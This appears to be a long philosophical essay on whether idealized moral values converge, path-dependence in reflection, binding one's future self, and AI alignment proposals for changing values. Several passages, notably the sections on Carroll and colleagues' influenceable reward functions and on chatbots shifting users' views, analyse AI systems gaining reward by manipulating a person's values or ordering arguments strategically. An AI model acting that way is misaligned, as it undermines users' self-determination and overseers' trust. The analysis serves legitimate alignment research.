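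Smith thought history gave some grounds for optimism, because moral arguments tend to produce agreement and have ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel replies that people have often agreed for other reasons: they shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, the dissenters were in no position to object, or everyone deferred to a religious authority. Smith needs cases in which facts and good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel says he offers none.

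*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect convergence in fully coherent desires as in fully coherent beliefs about what is true independently of experience. This seems too optimistic about desires. Anyone who follows the proof that P, Q and R conflict will accept it, but people who accept it still disagree about which claim to give up.

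Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon does not. Smith could show that one of them reasoned from bad premises only if he already knew what is desirable, which he had wanted to use convergence to establish. In 1994 he had suggested that reasoners who went wrong were guilty of group-think or arrogance. He now accepts that he could not identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were right.

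Smith has a new argument for a more limited convergence. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, and some do this better than others. Smith argues that ideal agents would reliably do what they have reason to do, without depending on luck. Other people could get in an agent's way, and so could the agent's later self if its desires conflicted with the agent's present ones. He concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and that none wants to interfere with anyone else's attempts to do so.

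These two desires would count heavily against Smart's ruler, who interferes with everyone by killing them. But they don't determine how many happy lives, if any, make up for a life of torture, so two agents could share both desires and still have N-ratios of 1 and 100. Sobel had also warned in 1999 that a philosopher can guarantee convergence by refusing to count anyone who reaches the wrong conclusions as a good reasoner. Smith comes close to this by making the two desires part of what it is to be an ideal agent, although he gives a reason for including them. Someone who lacks these desires could still ask why it matters to be a good example of an agent.

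If Smith's original claim is false, we don't have to conclude that nobody has reasons. *Converging on values* (1999) points out that we could instead reject his account of reasons, or accept that reasons differ from person to person. Sobel finds it absurd that he would have no reason to avoid pain merely because some other rational being had different desires.

### How the adviser learns

Brandt tells people to represent the facts vividly but doesn't say how. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, which affect their desires differently. Ines could learn about torture from a table of statistics, a survivor's testimony or a film. All three might be accurate, and each might leave her with a different N-ratio.

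Learning what whole lives are like is harder still. Sobel examined several ways to do it in a 1994 paper, which the writer Gwern summarizes in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser only reads descriptions of the lives, she may miss what she could learn only by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, she won't experience the later ones as someone without those memories would. An ordinary happy life might feel miraculous after a life of torture but dull after a life of bliss. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different stages may conflict, and she still needs some way to combine them.

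Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. As Shemmer explains it, an adviser who compares two lives has to see them from points of view that exclude each other. Rosati also noted that so much new information might change the adviser's character for the worse, and that Ines might reasonably say the adviser isn't really her. Don Loeb made the more practical objections that nobody could learn enough in one lifetime and that the adviser's judgements might keep changing as more information came in.

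Gwern replies that these critics demand an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could supply, and that limits on human minds need not apply to much more powerful ones. The second reply is a fair answer to Loeb's point about time, but it helps less with the order of learning, because a more powerful mind might still be affected by what it learned first. Tolerating small errors, as the first reply requires, makes sense only if there is a correct verdict for the adviser to approximate.

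In 2009 Sobel himself defended the use of informed desires against David Enoch, who had compared them to the reading on a watch. We have reason to change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Enoch argued that if a person's desires likewise determine what is good for her, nobody has a reason to improve them first. Sobel answered that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. When experts test which ice cream someone likes best, they clean the person's palate between samples and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They don't need a view about which flavour should win to do this.

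This is a good reason to tell Ines what torture is like, and to present the arguments in several orders. But nobody can remove the effect of one argument before she hears the next without making her forget it, and she may need to remember it to understand the reply. If her verdict still depends on the order, Sobel's tasters can at most average the verdicts. She also can't learn from better information about torture and happiness how much weight to put on a simple theory when it conflicts with her intuitions.

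Shemmer suggests a stricter rule, under which the adviser may recommend only desires that he could justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, although the information permits the conversion without requiring it, and who wants the actual person to convert too. The rule would remove some effects of the order in which someone reads arguments. If Ines's adviser gave up Q only because of which essay she read first, she could offer no such justification. But the rule also excludes good advice. An adviser who has found that she loves vanilla can't recommend it to someone who has tasted only chocolate, because experience caused her preference without justifying it. Shemmer concludes that the desires the rule allows fall short of our ordinary idea of a good life.

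### Choosing a way to idealize

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what makes one procedure for idealizing a person better than another. He had leaned towards the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value them. On this view, there is no independent truth about value, so nobody can choose a procedure by checking which one finds it.

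Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, but it can't explain the appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the being considers a terrible mistake. He doubts he could tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone badly astray while learning everything.

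He finds the same difficulty with ordinary books. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it would be glad to have done so, and one who didn't would be glad to have avoided it. Whether the idealized version of an altruist is still an altruist may depend on whether the procedure includes that novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure, and finds problems with all of them:

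- **Ignore the person's attitudes.** The best candidate is full information. But people might respond differently to the same information in a different order, and information alone doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between values. Someone still has to decide, for example, how much a theory's simplicity should count against intuition, as Beisbart and colleagues did when they set the weights in their model.
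- **Use the person's present attitudes.** Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, does this in part by appealing to the person one wishes to be. But Ines may have conflicting wishes about that too. She may also trust a method until she learns that it would make her give up Q, and then reasonably reject the method instead.
- **Use the attitudes she would have after idealization.** This is circular, like telling a group to choose its voting system by a vote under the best system. Many procedures would also approve of themselves, since a person who has been successfully brainwashed may regard the brainwashing as an awakening.

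More checking doesn't remove the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who spend a thousand years examining every step of his reasoning. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or give them a billion years, or add other copies to check the first ten.

The different procedures might still agree on a lot. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake even if they disagree about other things. The same idea gives Ines a partial ranking of futures. Suppose her idealized selves have N-ratios between 3 and 40. They would all welcome a future with 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and reject one with only two. They would disagree about futures with ratios between 3 and 40, so her values would be underdefined there.

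Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact he can respond to. Ines can likewise listen to many imagined advisers, but she has to decide how much to trust each one. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary when no standard governs it.

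### Values to discover and values to form

Lukas Gloor, who also defends tranquilism, draws a similar conclusion but gives discovery a larger role. He imagines a person reflecting under the best possible conditions, with unlimited time and any help she wants. If she would reach the same values every time, her idealized values are "here for us to discover". If she would reach very different values on different occasions, or never settle on any, she has to form them by committing to some principles. Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and that people underestimate how much of their values they have to form.

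Gloor also distinguishes two ways of reflecting, with many degrees between them. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions, while a conservative person protects some convictions from the start and reflects only on the rest. For instance, an open-minded Ines would let any argument change her view of Q, whereas a conservative Ines might treat Q as settled and ask only which theory fits it best. He doesn't think either approach is always better, but he advises nearly everyone against the extremes. Open-minded reflection has to become more conservative eventually, or it would never produce an answer.

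Moral realists can say that this should happen when the person knows enough to recognize the right answer. Gloor rejects realism and doubts that there is an ideal moment. He compares doing good to being fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter both train to be fit, and neither is wrong about what fitness is, because it can be defined precisely in more than one way. The marathon runner can know this and still keep running marathons.

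One argument for staying open-minded is that Ines has nothing to lose by it. If all good paths lead to the same values, she gains by waiting to find out what they are, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. Gloor objects that this is true only for someone without firm convictions. If Ines is already devoted to preventing torture, and reflection might lead her to a different goal for arbitrary reasons, she could lose something she cares about now.

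Looking back, Gloor says it doesn't seem as if he stumbled randomly through the possible views. He tried to follow logical arguments and deeply held intuitions, he thinks he made progress, and he expects to change his mind again for similar reasons. This is some evidence against Dai's suspicion that moral reasoning is a random walk, but weaker evidence that another path would have led Gloor to the same place. In the invented example, the order of the arguments affected where Ines ended up, even though neither argument moved her at random. The choice-blindness experiments also give reason to be cautious about reports like Gloor's.

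### Divergence as error

A realist doesn't have to accept that Ines must create anything. In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes three views that differ on what it would mean if two careful paths led her to different values.

| View | What makes something valuable | What it means if careful paths diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, and ideal reflection always finds the truth | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | At least one path was not ideal |
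| Realism, and ideal reflection can miss the truth | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | At least one path ended in error, perhaps without any fault in the reasoning |
| Idealizing subjectivism | The person's idealized attitudes | She has no single set of idealized values, unless one path has special authority |

On either realist view, at least one of Shinger and Shcanlon is wrong, however well they reasoned. But knowing this doesn't help Ines work out which path went wrong, and she might never find out if ideal reflection can miss the truth.

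Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that idealizing subjectivism might be only an interim theory, useful until people understand what morality is. An account of mathematics could likewise say that Ines should believe whatever an idealized version of her would believe. That seems a poor account now, because better ones are available, but it might have served well when people understood mathematics less. Carlsmith replied that he used to see idealizing subjectivism this way, since reflecting as well as possible seemed the best strategy on all three views. He now doubts that "reflecting as well as possible" describes a definite procedure. Dai also thinks Carlsmith is too quick to reject realism on the grounds that realists can't answer some hard questions, since there may be answers that humans haven't been clever enough to find.

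Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defends idealization as a useful rule of thumb, though not as a definition of what is good. He suggests improving a person's situation in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next step. Ines might begin by removing an obvious problem, such as exhaustion or a threat to her life, which would put her in a better position to choose the next step. This avoids handing everything over at once to an incomprehensible being. Carlsmith agrees that the process is reasonable to trust.

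Christiano accepts that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that an early one could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. He thinks the method becomes less useful after the most obvious problems are gone. Small steps can also add up to a large change. Suppose Ines approves of any step that raises her N-ratio by no more than a tenth. After 25 steps of a tenth each, it would be more than ten times as high, and Ines as she was at the start might be horrified by the result. If she approved of small reductions too, she could end up just as far in the other direction.

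### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for convergence would come from people who started with very different values, met the same arguments in different orders, and ended up close together. Sobel's objection about history applies here too. The participants would need to come from different cultures and to agree because of the arguments, not because they trusted the same teacher. The evidence would be stronger still if different methods of reflection led to the same result, since Carlsmith's main worry is that nobody can say which method is best.

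Even then, twenty arguments can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If researchers could restart Ines thirty times with the arguments in random order, and she reached the same view every time, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one order in ten would lead her to a different view. In practice they would have to test thirty different people. Agreement among them would show that the order mattered little in that group, but Ines might still be an exception.

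Evidence against convergence is harder to interpret, because someone can always say that the participants hadn't reflected for long enough. It would help to know whether the gap between groups closes over time. Suppose that after reading the same essays in different orders, two groups differ by 20 percentage points in how many approve of a certain future. If the difference falls to 10 points after a year and 5 after two, they may eventually agree. If it instead falls to 14, 11 and then 9.5, it seems to be levelling off at about 8. A lasting gap would be stronger evidence if the two groups had compared their reasoning and neither had found a mistake in the other's.

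Agreement would not prove that people had found the right values either. Carlsmith suggests that everyone might become captivated by some idea on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. An experience machine could have this effect if everyone who entered it came out convinced that nothing else mattered. All paths would then lead to the same values, but people who had not yet entered might have good reason to stay out.

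Nobody has run a test like this, but Carlsmith guesses that individual reasoners would be fairly sensitive to where they start. The long dispute between thoughtful utilitarians over torture gives that guess some support. They agree that torture is terrible and that nobody should cause it for fun, but they have not agreed on an N-ratio.

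## The case for and against fixing present values

If reflection could take Ines to an N-ratio of 3 or 40 depending on her path, she may prefer not to rely on it. She could write down her present values and ask others to act on them even if she later changes her mind. Her value profile would then be a fixed specification for making decisions.

### Why today's values might come first

Ines doesn't yet hold the values she will have in ten years, and if she dislikes the prospect of them, it is hard to see why she should serve them. She can also calculate what she would lose by changing her values. The world in the earlier example scored +900 at her N-ratio of 1 and −9,000 at 100. If she moves to 100 before anyone creates this world, she will refuse to create it, which by her present standard loses 900 units of value. New facts could improve her decisions by that standard, but new weights alone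 could at best leave them unchanged.

The way people's values change gives her another reason. Lyu and colleagues made people more utilitarian or more deontological depending on which chatbot they happened to get, and many people reverse their judgements of dilemmas from one week to the next for no apparent reason. If Ines's N-ratio has risen by next year, the cause might be a good argument, or just a persuasive friend or a bad winter. None of these would change a record made today.

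The problem with the argument about what would be lost is that Ines could have made it at any age. In *Premise one*, part of a series on how values change, Ammann (2023) describes a child who cares about animals and wants to be a vet, but later comes to care about the arts and wants to be a violinist. By the child's standard, every hour of violin practice is an hour taken from sick animals. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the child should have committed their adult self to becoming a vet.

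The claim that only present values count also gives Ines no lasting reason to keep the record. A year from now, her present values will be the ones she has then, and the claim implies that she should discard the record if it no longer matches them. To defend a fixed specification, she has to claim that she may bind her future self.

### The Russian who bound his later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses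 them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might well feel bound to refuse her husband. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, I can't release you by begging for one, because addiction clouds my judgement. The same is true of Odysseus tied to the mast, who was under extraordinary temptation. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise, and Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the husband's judgement. So the wife is still bound only if the man asking her is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

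Parfit's account of personal identity allows for this. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival is like a nation's in that it consists in connections, which for a person are those of memory, intention and character. These can be stronger or weaker, and beyond them there is no fact about whether someone is still the same person. Where the connections are weak, we can describe a life in terms of successive selves, as historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods. The wife can then see her promise as a commitment to someone who no longer exists and so can't release her.

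Part of the story's appeal comes from the young man's ideals. In the 1984 version, which *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes, he even calls his future self "corrupted". Suppose instead that a young landowner believes peasants are fit only for serfdom, fears that age will make him soft, and gets his wife to promise never to let him free them. If he asks her at fifty to let him free them, few people will admire her for refusing. Both husbands have the same claim to bind their later selves, so our reactions must differ because we think the first man's earlier views and the second man's later views are better.

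Beck objects that Parfit applies his theory to only half of the case. If the middle-aged man is a different self, he can't release the wife from her promise. But Parfit also holds that one self can't bind another by a promise, and the young man is signing away land that his later self will inherit. After some twenty years, the wife may also be a later self who never promised anything. If the husband has changed only in part, he keeps some power to release her and she keeps some obligation to refuse, and Beck thinks we can't tell whether these cancel out.

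Ines faces the same difficulty. If she is the same person in ten years, she can withdraw today's instructions as long as her judgement is sound, but if she is a different person, today's Ines needs a reason why she may decide for that person. She could answer that the future of humanity doesn't belong to anyone, so she isn't signing away an inheritance. That is a fair reply to Beck, but it also means that neither the earlier nor the later Ines has a special claim to decide, so the decision should depend on which of them has the better-founded view.

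Parfit's remarks about addiction suggest a more modest policy. Ines could ask others to ignore any change that comes from clouded judgement and to respect the rest. This would protect her against much of what she fears, but someone would have to decide which changes came from clouded judgement.

### What a fixed record would miss

A person who expects to learn has a reason not to fix her present values. Ammann describes Clara, who at first understands honesty as not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out deceiving people in other ways. If Clara had fixed her values before that change, anyone acting for her could have kept deceiving people with carefully chosen true statements while following her instructions exactly.

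Ammann argues that such gaps are unavoidable. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never considered and have no view about. They could have had a hidden view all along only if their picture of the world already contained everything they would ever evaluate, which is hard to believe of minds with limited capacity. In these situations, a fixed specification either gives no answer or gives one its author never considered. For instance, if Ines chose her N-ratio by thinking about human lives, others might apply it to insects.

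The philosopher Richard Pettigrew met the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having adopted. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, give each self a weight, and choose the option with the best weighted average. In these terms, a fixed specification gives all the weight to the self who wrote it, even once that self is in the past. Few adults would give all the weight to the self they were at eight.

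Giving every future self equal weight in an average would also be a mistake. If Ines learns that someone will brainwash her next year, she has no reason to start serving the values she will have afterwards. The weight a future self deserves must therefore depend partly on how that self acquired its values.

Fixing values is most dangerous when nobody can undo it. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, meaning that one set of values has such firm control that later criticism has no effect. Many defenders of slavery were confident they were right, and abolition was possible because other people could still oppose them. Ines has reason to suspect that some of her values are mistaken, even if she can't say which. Vinding, Singer and Shlegeris all gave up views they had thought about carefully, and she has no evidence that she is more reliable than they were. But leaving values open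 is also risky, because someone could corrupt them and then lock them in.

### How likely a change would have to be

Suppose Ines can create that world, with its 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and nobody will be able to undo it. There is a probability p that she will later move from an N-ratio of 1 to one of 100, and she wants to judge the world by whichever view she ends up with. The expected value of creating it is

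900 × (1 − p) − 9,000 × p = 900 − 9,900p,

which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Ines could be 90 per cent sure of keeping her present view and still have reason not to create the world.

This calculation assumes that happiness is worth the same on both views and that suffering counts for more on the second. But an N-ratio of 100 also describes someone who thinks suffering is as bad as before and happiness is worth a hundredth as much. That person scores the world at 10 − 100 = −90. The expected value is then 900 − 990p, which is negative only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A third possibility is that suffering counts ten times as much as before and happiness a tenth as much.

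| How Ines gets from 1 to 100 | Score at 100 | Creating the world is a mistake if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | −9,000 | 9% |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much, happiness a tenth | −900 | 50% |
| Happiness counts a hundredth as much | −90 | 91% |

Once Ines has an N-ratio of 100, she will make the same choices whichever row describes her, because multiplying all her scores by the same positive number never changes which option scores highest. Her choices therefore can't show which row is right. But the calculation depends on how a unit on one view compares with a unit on the other, and neither view specifies this. Pettigrew's averages depend on the same comparison. If Ines gives her two selves equal weight, the world averages −4,050 on the first row's scale and +405 on the last row's.

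Her reasons for changing her mind might suggest which scale to use. If a survivor's testimony convinces her that torture is far worse than she had thought, it makes sense to keep the value of happiness fixed. If tranquilism convinces her that most pleasure is only relief, it makes more sense to keep the value of suffering fixed. But she may change her mind for both reasons at once, or for a reason that favours neither scale, such as a new distrust of simple theories.

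Ines can avoid the problem if she can wait until she knows which view she will end up with. Suppose p is 5 per cent. Creating the world now has an expected value of 405 on the scale in the first row and 850.5 on the scale in the last. If she waits and creates the world only if she still approves of it, the expected value is 855 on either scale. If she loses nothing by waiting and trusts her later view, she does better by waiting, whatever scale is used to compare the two views.

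The scale matters again if she doesn't fully trust her later view. Suppose some moves to 100 would come from learning and others from drift, which she wants to ignore. On the first row's scale, waiting saves her 9,000 if she then learns that the world is bad, and loses her 900 if drift makes her refuse a good one. She should therefore wait unless more than 10 in 11 moves to 100 would be drift. On the last row's scale, learning saves her only 90 and drift still loses her 900, so she should wait only if fewer than 1 in 11 would be drift.

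### Which changes of value are acceptable

Ammann distinguishes three ways values can change. A person can replace a value, as Anna does when she stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about the moral status of animals. They can add one, as Bob does when he comes to value compassion as well as courage. Or they can refine one, as Clara does with honesty. Ammann counts these as genuine changes only if the person's values could have developed differently. Clara, for example, might have concentrated on whether white lies are acceptable. If only one outcome had been possible, she would merely have been unfolding a value she already had.

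On this definition, every genuine change of values is path-dependent, at least in a broad sense. Path-dependence therefore can't be what makes a change unacceptable. Otherwise, people could never acceptably change their values.

Ammann calls acceptable changes in values "legitimate", a word that political philosophers use for procedures. A government can come to power legitimately and still pass bad laws. Similarly, a person can acquire mistaken values legitimately or good ones illegitimately. Ammann's main test is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the change and can still question or reverse it.

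People can direct a change in their values without knowing exactly where it will lead. Someone might set out to love poetry before they can see what is good about it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration and considers it a rational way to acquire values, because the person already partly grasps what they are trying to appreciate. Other changes are harder to direct. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes that transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, can alter people's values in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. If a change were legitimate only when people knew beforehand what it would be like, becoming a parent would almost never be legitimate.

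Ines might reach an N-ratio of 100 by spending a year reading Vinding, looking for the best replies and arguing with people who disagree. That change would be legitimate even if reading the same books in another order would have left her at 1. If she instead reached 100 by joining a group that cut her off from her friends and punished doubt, the change would not be legitimate, even if 100 were the right answer.

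A chatbot secretly instructed to raise her N-ratio, like the one Teng and colleagues used to shift people's ratings, is a harder case. The change seems illegitimate because she can't allow for what the chatbot leaves out if she doesn't know it is being selective. It could become legitimate if someone told her about the instructions and showed her the other side, and she still held the new view.

Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle every case, and the young Russian's case shows one reason why. At twenty-five, he exercises self-determination by preventing himself from directing his life at fifty. A test based on respect for self-determination doesn't settle whether we should respect his choice at twenty-five or his choice at fifty.

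*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies the idea to AI systems, which should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that permanently acted on Ines's present profile would not need to manipulate her, but if she changed her mind for good reasons, it would keep acting on the old profile.

### Moral learning in conversations with a chatbot

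Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to draw a similar line in real conversations. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person's value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to that person's own values. Their example is someone who believes a forest matters but gives way to unnoticed pressure in a conversation and decides that economic needs should come first.

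A transcript rarely shows someone's authentic values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, which depends on how far users hand their moral judgements to the chatbot. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the paper's four authors, gives the rates in its own summary.

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user typically does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
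| Mild | Occasionally asks what the chatbot thinks is right, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for moral verdicts | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically puts the chatbot's moral judgement above their own | 1 in 2,100 |

At these rates, someone who had three conversations a day would have about six moderate or severe ones in a year. The number would vary widely between users, because these problems are much more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and seldom pushed back. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average.

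Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. For a case to count, the user had to adopt a value because of the chatbot and then express regret or discomfort about its influence. They told the classifier not to count "genuine moral learning". People who are learning engage with the reasons, push back, and arrive at a view that fits their deeper commitments, and they tend to say that they have decided something. People with distorted judgements adopt the chatbot's moral framing wholesale and later say that it talked them into a view they don't really hold.

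The researchers found no such case among the 1.5 million conversations, but they found apparent cases in the sample of rated conversations, and users rated these less favourably than average. Finding none in the larger sample is weak evidence that distortion is rare, because they looked at each conversation separately. A person who regretted a change a month later would show up only if they came back and explained what had happened.

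The study also gives little information about changes in ethical theory. The classifier treated abstract philosophical discussion as a low-stakes topic, like choosing entertainment, so it would tend to rate a conversation about N-ratios as less severe than an equally one-sided conversation about a divorce.

Relying on regret is also a problem because the most successful manipulation causes no regret. If a chatbot talked Ines into an N-ratio of 100 by withholding the best replies, and she never found out, she would sincerely say that she had decided for herself, which is the kind of statement Sharma and colleagues list as a sign of learning.

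## Ways to specify values that may change

A fixed specification ignores any good reason Ines later finds to change her mind. She could instead ask others to act on whatever she values when they act. But if they can also influence her, they may find it easier to change her values than to satisfy them.

### Following a person's current values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a formal model of an AI system that serves one person. In the usual model, a reward function scores every action, and the system tries to maximize the expected total score. In the paper's model, the scores also depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The same action can therefore get different scores, depending on which θ the system uses to score it.

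In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score each showing at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. A system that counts Bob's opinion at each moment loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at every step, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step on. The unconverted Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, so no way of acting is best by both standards. The mathematics doesn't determine which standard to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with a different story, the same numbers could describe an influence that seems desirable.

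A fixed specification would use Bob's initial scores throughout. This protects him from conversion if he starts using the system early enough. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts, the system will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers. A fixed specification can also lead people away from the values it records. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system acting on this ambition encourages him to become one, and he comes to hate being a poet. The system then keeps him writing poetry to fulfill an ambition he no longer has.

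Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, and find a weakness in each.

| Scores that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting values |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help the person improve on those values |
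| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still permits influence such as clickbait |
| One privileged set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system could take advantage of path-dependence without lying to Ines. In the first invented example, she accepted a future with four units of happiness for each unit of suffering only if she heard the argument about torture before the objection to it. A system that could easily create such a future, and was rewarded for her final approval, would therefore give her that argument first. It could still present both the argument and the objection fairly and in full.

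Stuart Armstrong, who described underdefined values, concludes from cases like this that if accidents such as the order in which people hear arguments determine what they value, a sufficiently capable agent can choose their values by controlling those accidents.

### Describing a process of reflection

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on people's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He specified how to work out people's values but did not list them.

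The Arbital entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains extrapolation for a single person. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you might bring the lemonade because you think they would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. A full extrapolation would start from a model of the person's mind, add true beliefs, let the person consider more arguments, and give them more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. The person's extrapolated volition is what this improved version of them would want.

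Arbital's example of the ancient Greeks shows the advantage over a list. If they had told a powerful machine what to promote, they might have included glorious death in battle. They would have done better to ask for whatever they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments.

This approach also removes one reason to manipulate people. On Arbital's account, what is right for Ines depends on her actual mind at a particular moment, so a pill that made her approve of murder would not make murder right, and a system would gain nothing by changing her values next year. But although Ines can be wrong about what she values, nothing she learns next year about good reflection can change the process once it has started from her mind today.

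Path-dependence causes trouble when designers have to simulate how someone's values would change. Arbital treats the result as a fixed fact, like the number of apples on a table, that a good enough calculation would find. But if the result depends on which argument the simulated Ines hears first, each order can give a different result, and "what she would want after hearing more arguments" doesn't specify which order to use. The designers also have to exclude influences that change people's minds without being good arguments, such as Arbital's example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. Arbital proposes to separate valid arguments from the rest by conditions that people would endorse, but Ines may endorse different conditions at different points in the simulation.

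Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses such disagreement. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes its central formula, which covers our wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The first phrase seems to refer to different results for the same people, and the second to conflicts between people. On this reading, the system would follow the partial ranking of futures that Ines's idealized selves share and take no instruction from them where they disagree.

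The formula does not specify how much agreement counts as convergence. If 90 out of 100 simulations of Ines reject some future, a designer could count that as convergence or not. The 100 simulations also have to be a fair sample. A designer who had every simulation read Vinding's essays first might find strong agreement and learn nothing about the effect of order.

### Recording gains in wisdom

Klingefjord and colleagues want a specification that people can inspect, so they ask real people which values are wiser than others. They use the answers to build a moral graph, in which each point is a value and each arrow leads from one value to another that most participants consider wiser in a particular context.

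In their method, a participant discusses with GPT-4 how a chatbot should answer a question that someone might ask it, and GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. GPT-4 then writes a "values card" from the answers. Someone who says they value honesty might get a card about noticing the limits of their evidence, or one about noticing how others could misread their words. The method excludes considerations that are only a means to something else, and is meant to uncover the experiences that led people to adopt slogans such as "abortion is murder".

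GPT-4 then writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. A new value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The new value might replace the old one by clarifying what mattered about it or by balancing it with something else.

In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The participants discussed a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

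Eighty-nine per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The arrows almost never led in a circle, even though the topics were divisive. To rank the values, the researchers used PageRank, a method from web search that gives more weight to an arrow from a highly ranked value. "Informed autonomy", the value that women who had had or considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose in this ranking as the researchers included more participants, but fell slightly when they counted votes instead. The researchers take this as evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, though it is a single example.

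Agreement about these stories is weaker evidence that one value is wiser than another, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants were therefore judging a case for the change. As in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a chatbot may be able to persuade people in either direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants. They could test this by showing some participants a story about a move from autonomy to authority and others an equally persuasive story about the reverse. If most people in both groups said that the character became wiser, the arrow's direction would depend on which story the researchers used.

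A change like Ines's would also be hard to put in the graph, because someone who moves from classical to negative utilitarianism has not obviously clarified what mattered about the old view, and people have moved in both directions. If participants who had just read Vinding drew an arrow one way and those who had just read Smart drew it the other way, the graph would contain a loop. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop and ignored it. They say their method cannot handle such cases and suggest voting, or separate models for people with different values. In about 4 per cent of cases they left out a recommendation because they could not resolve a conflict.

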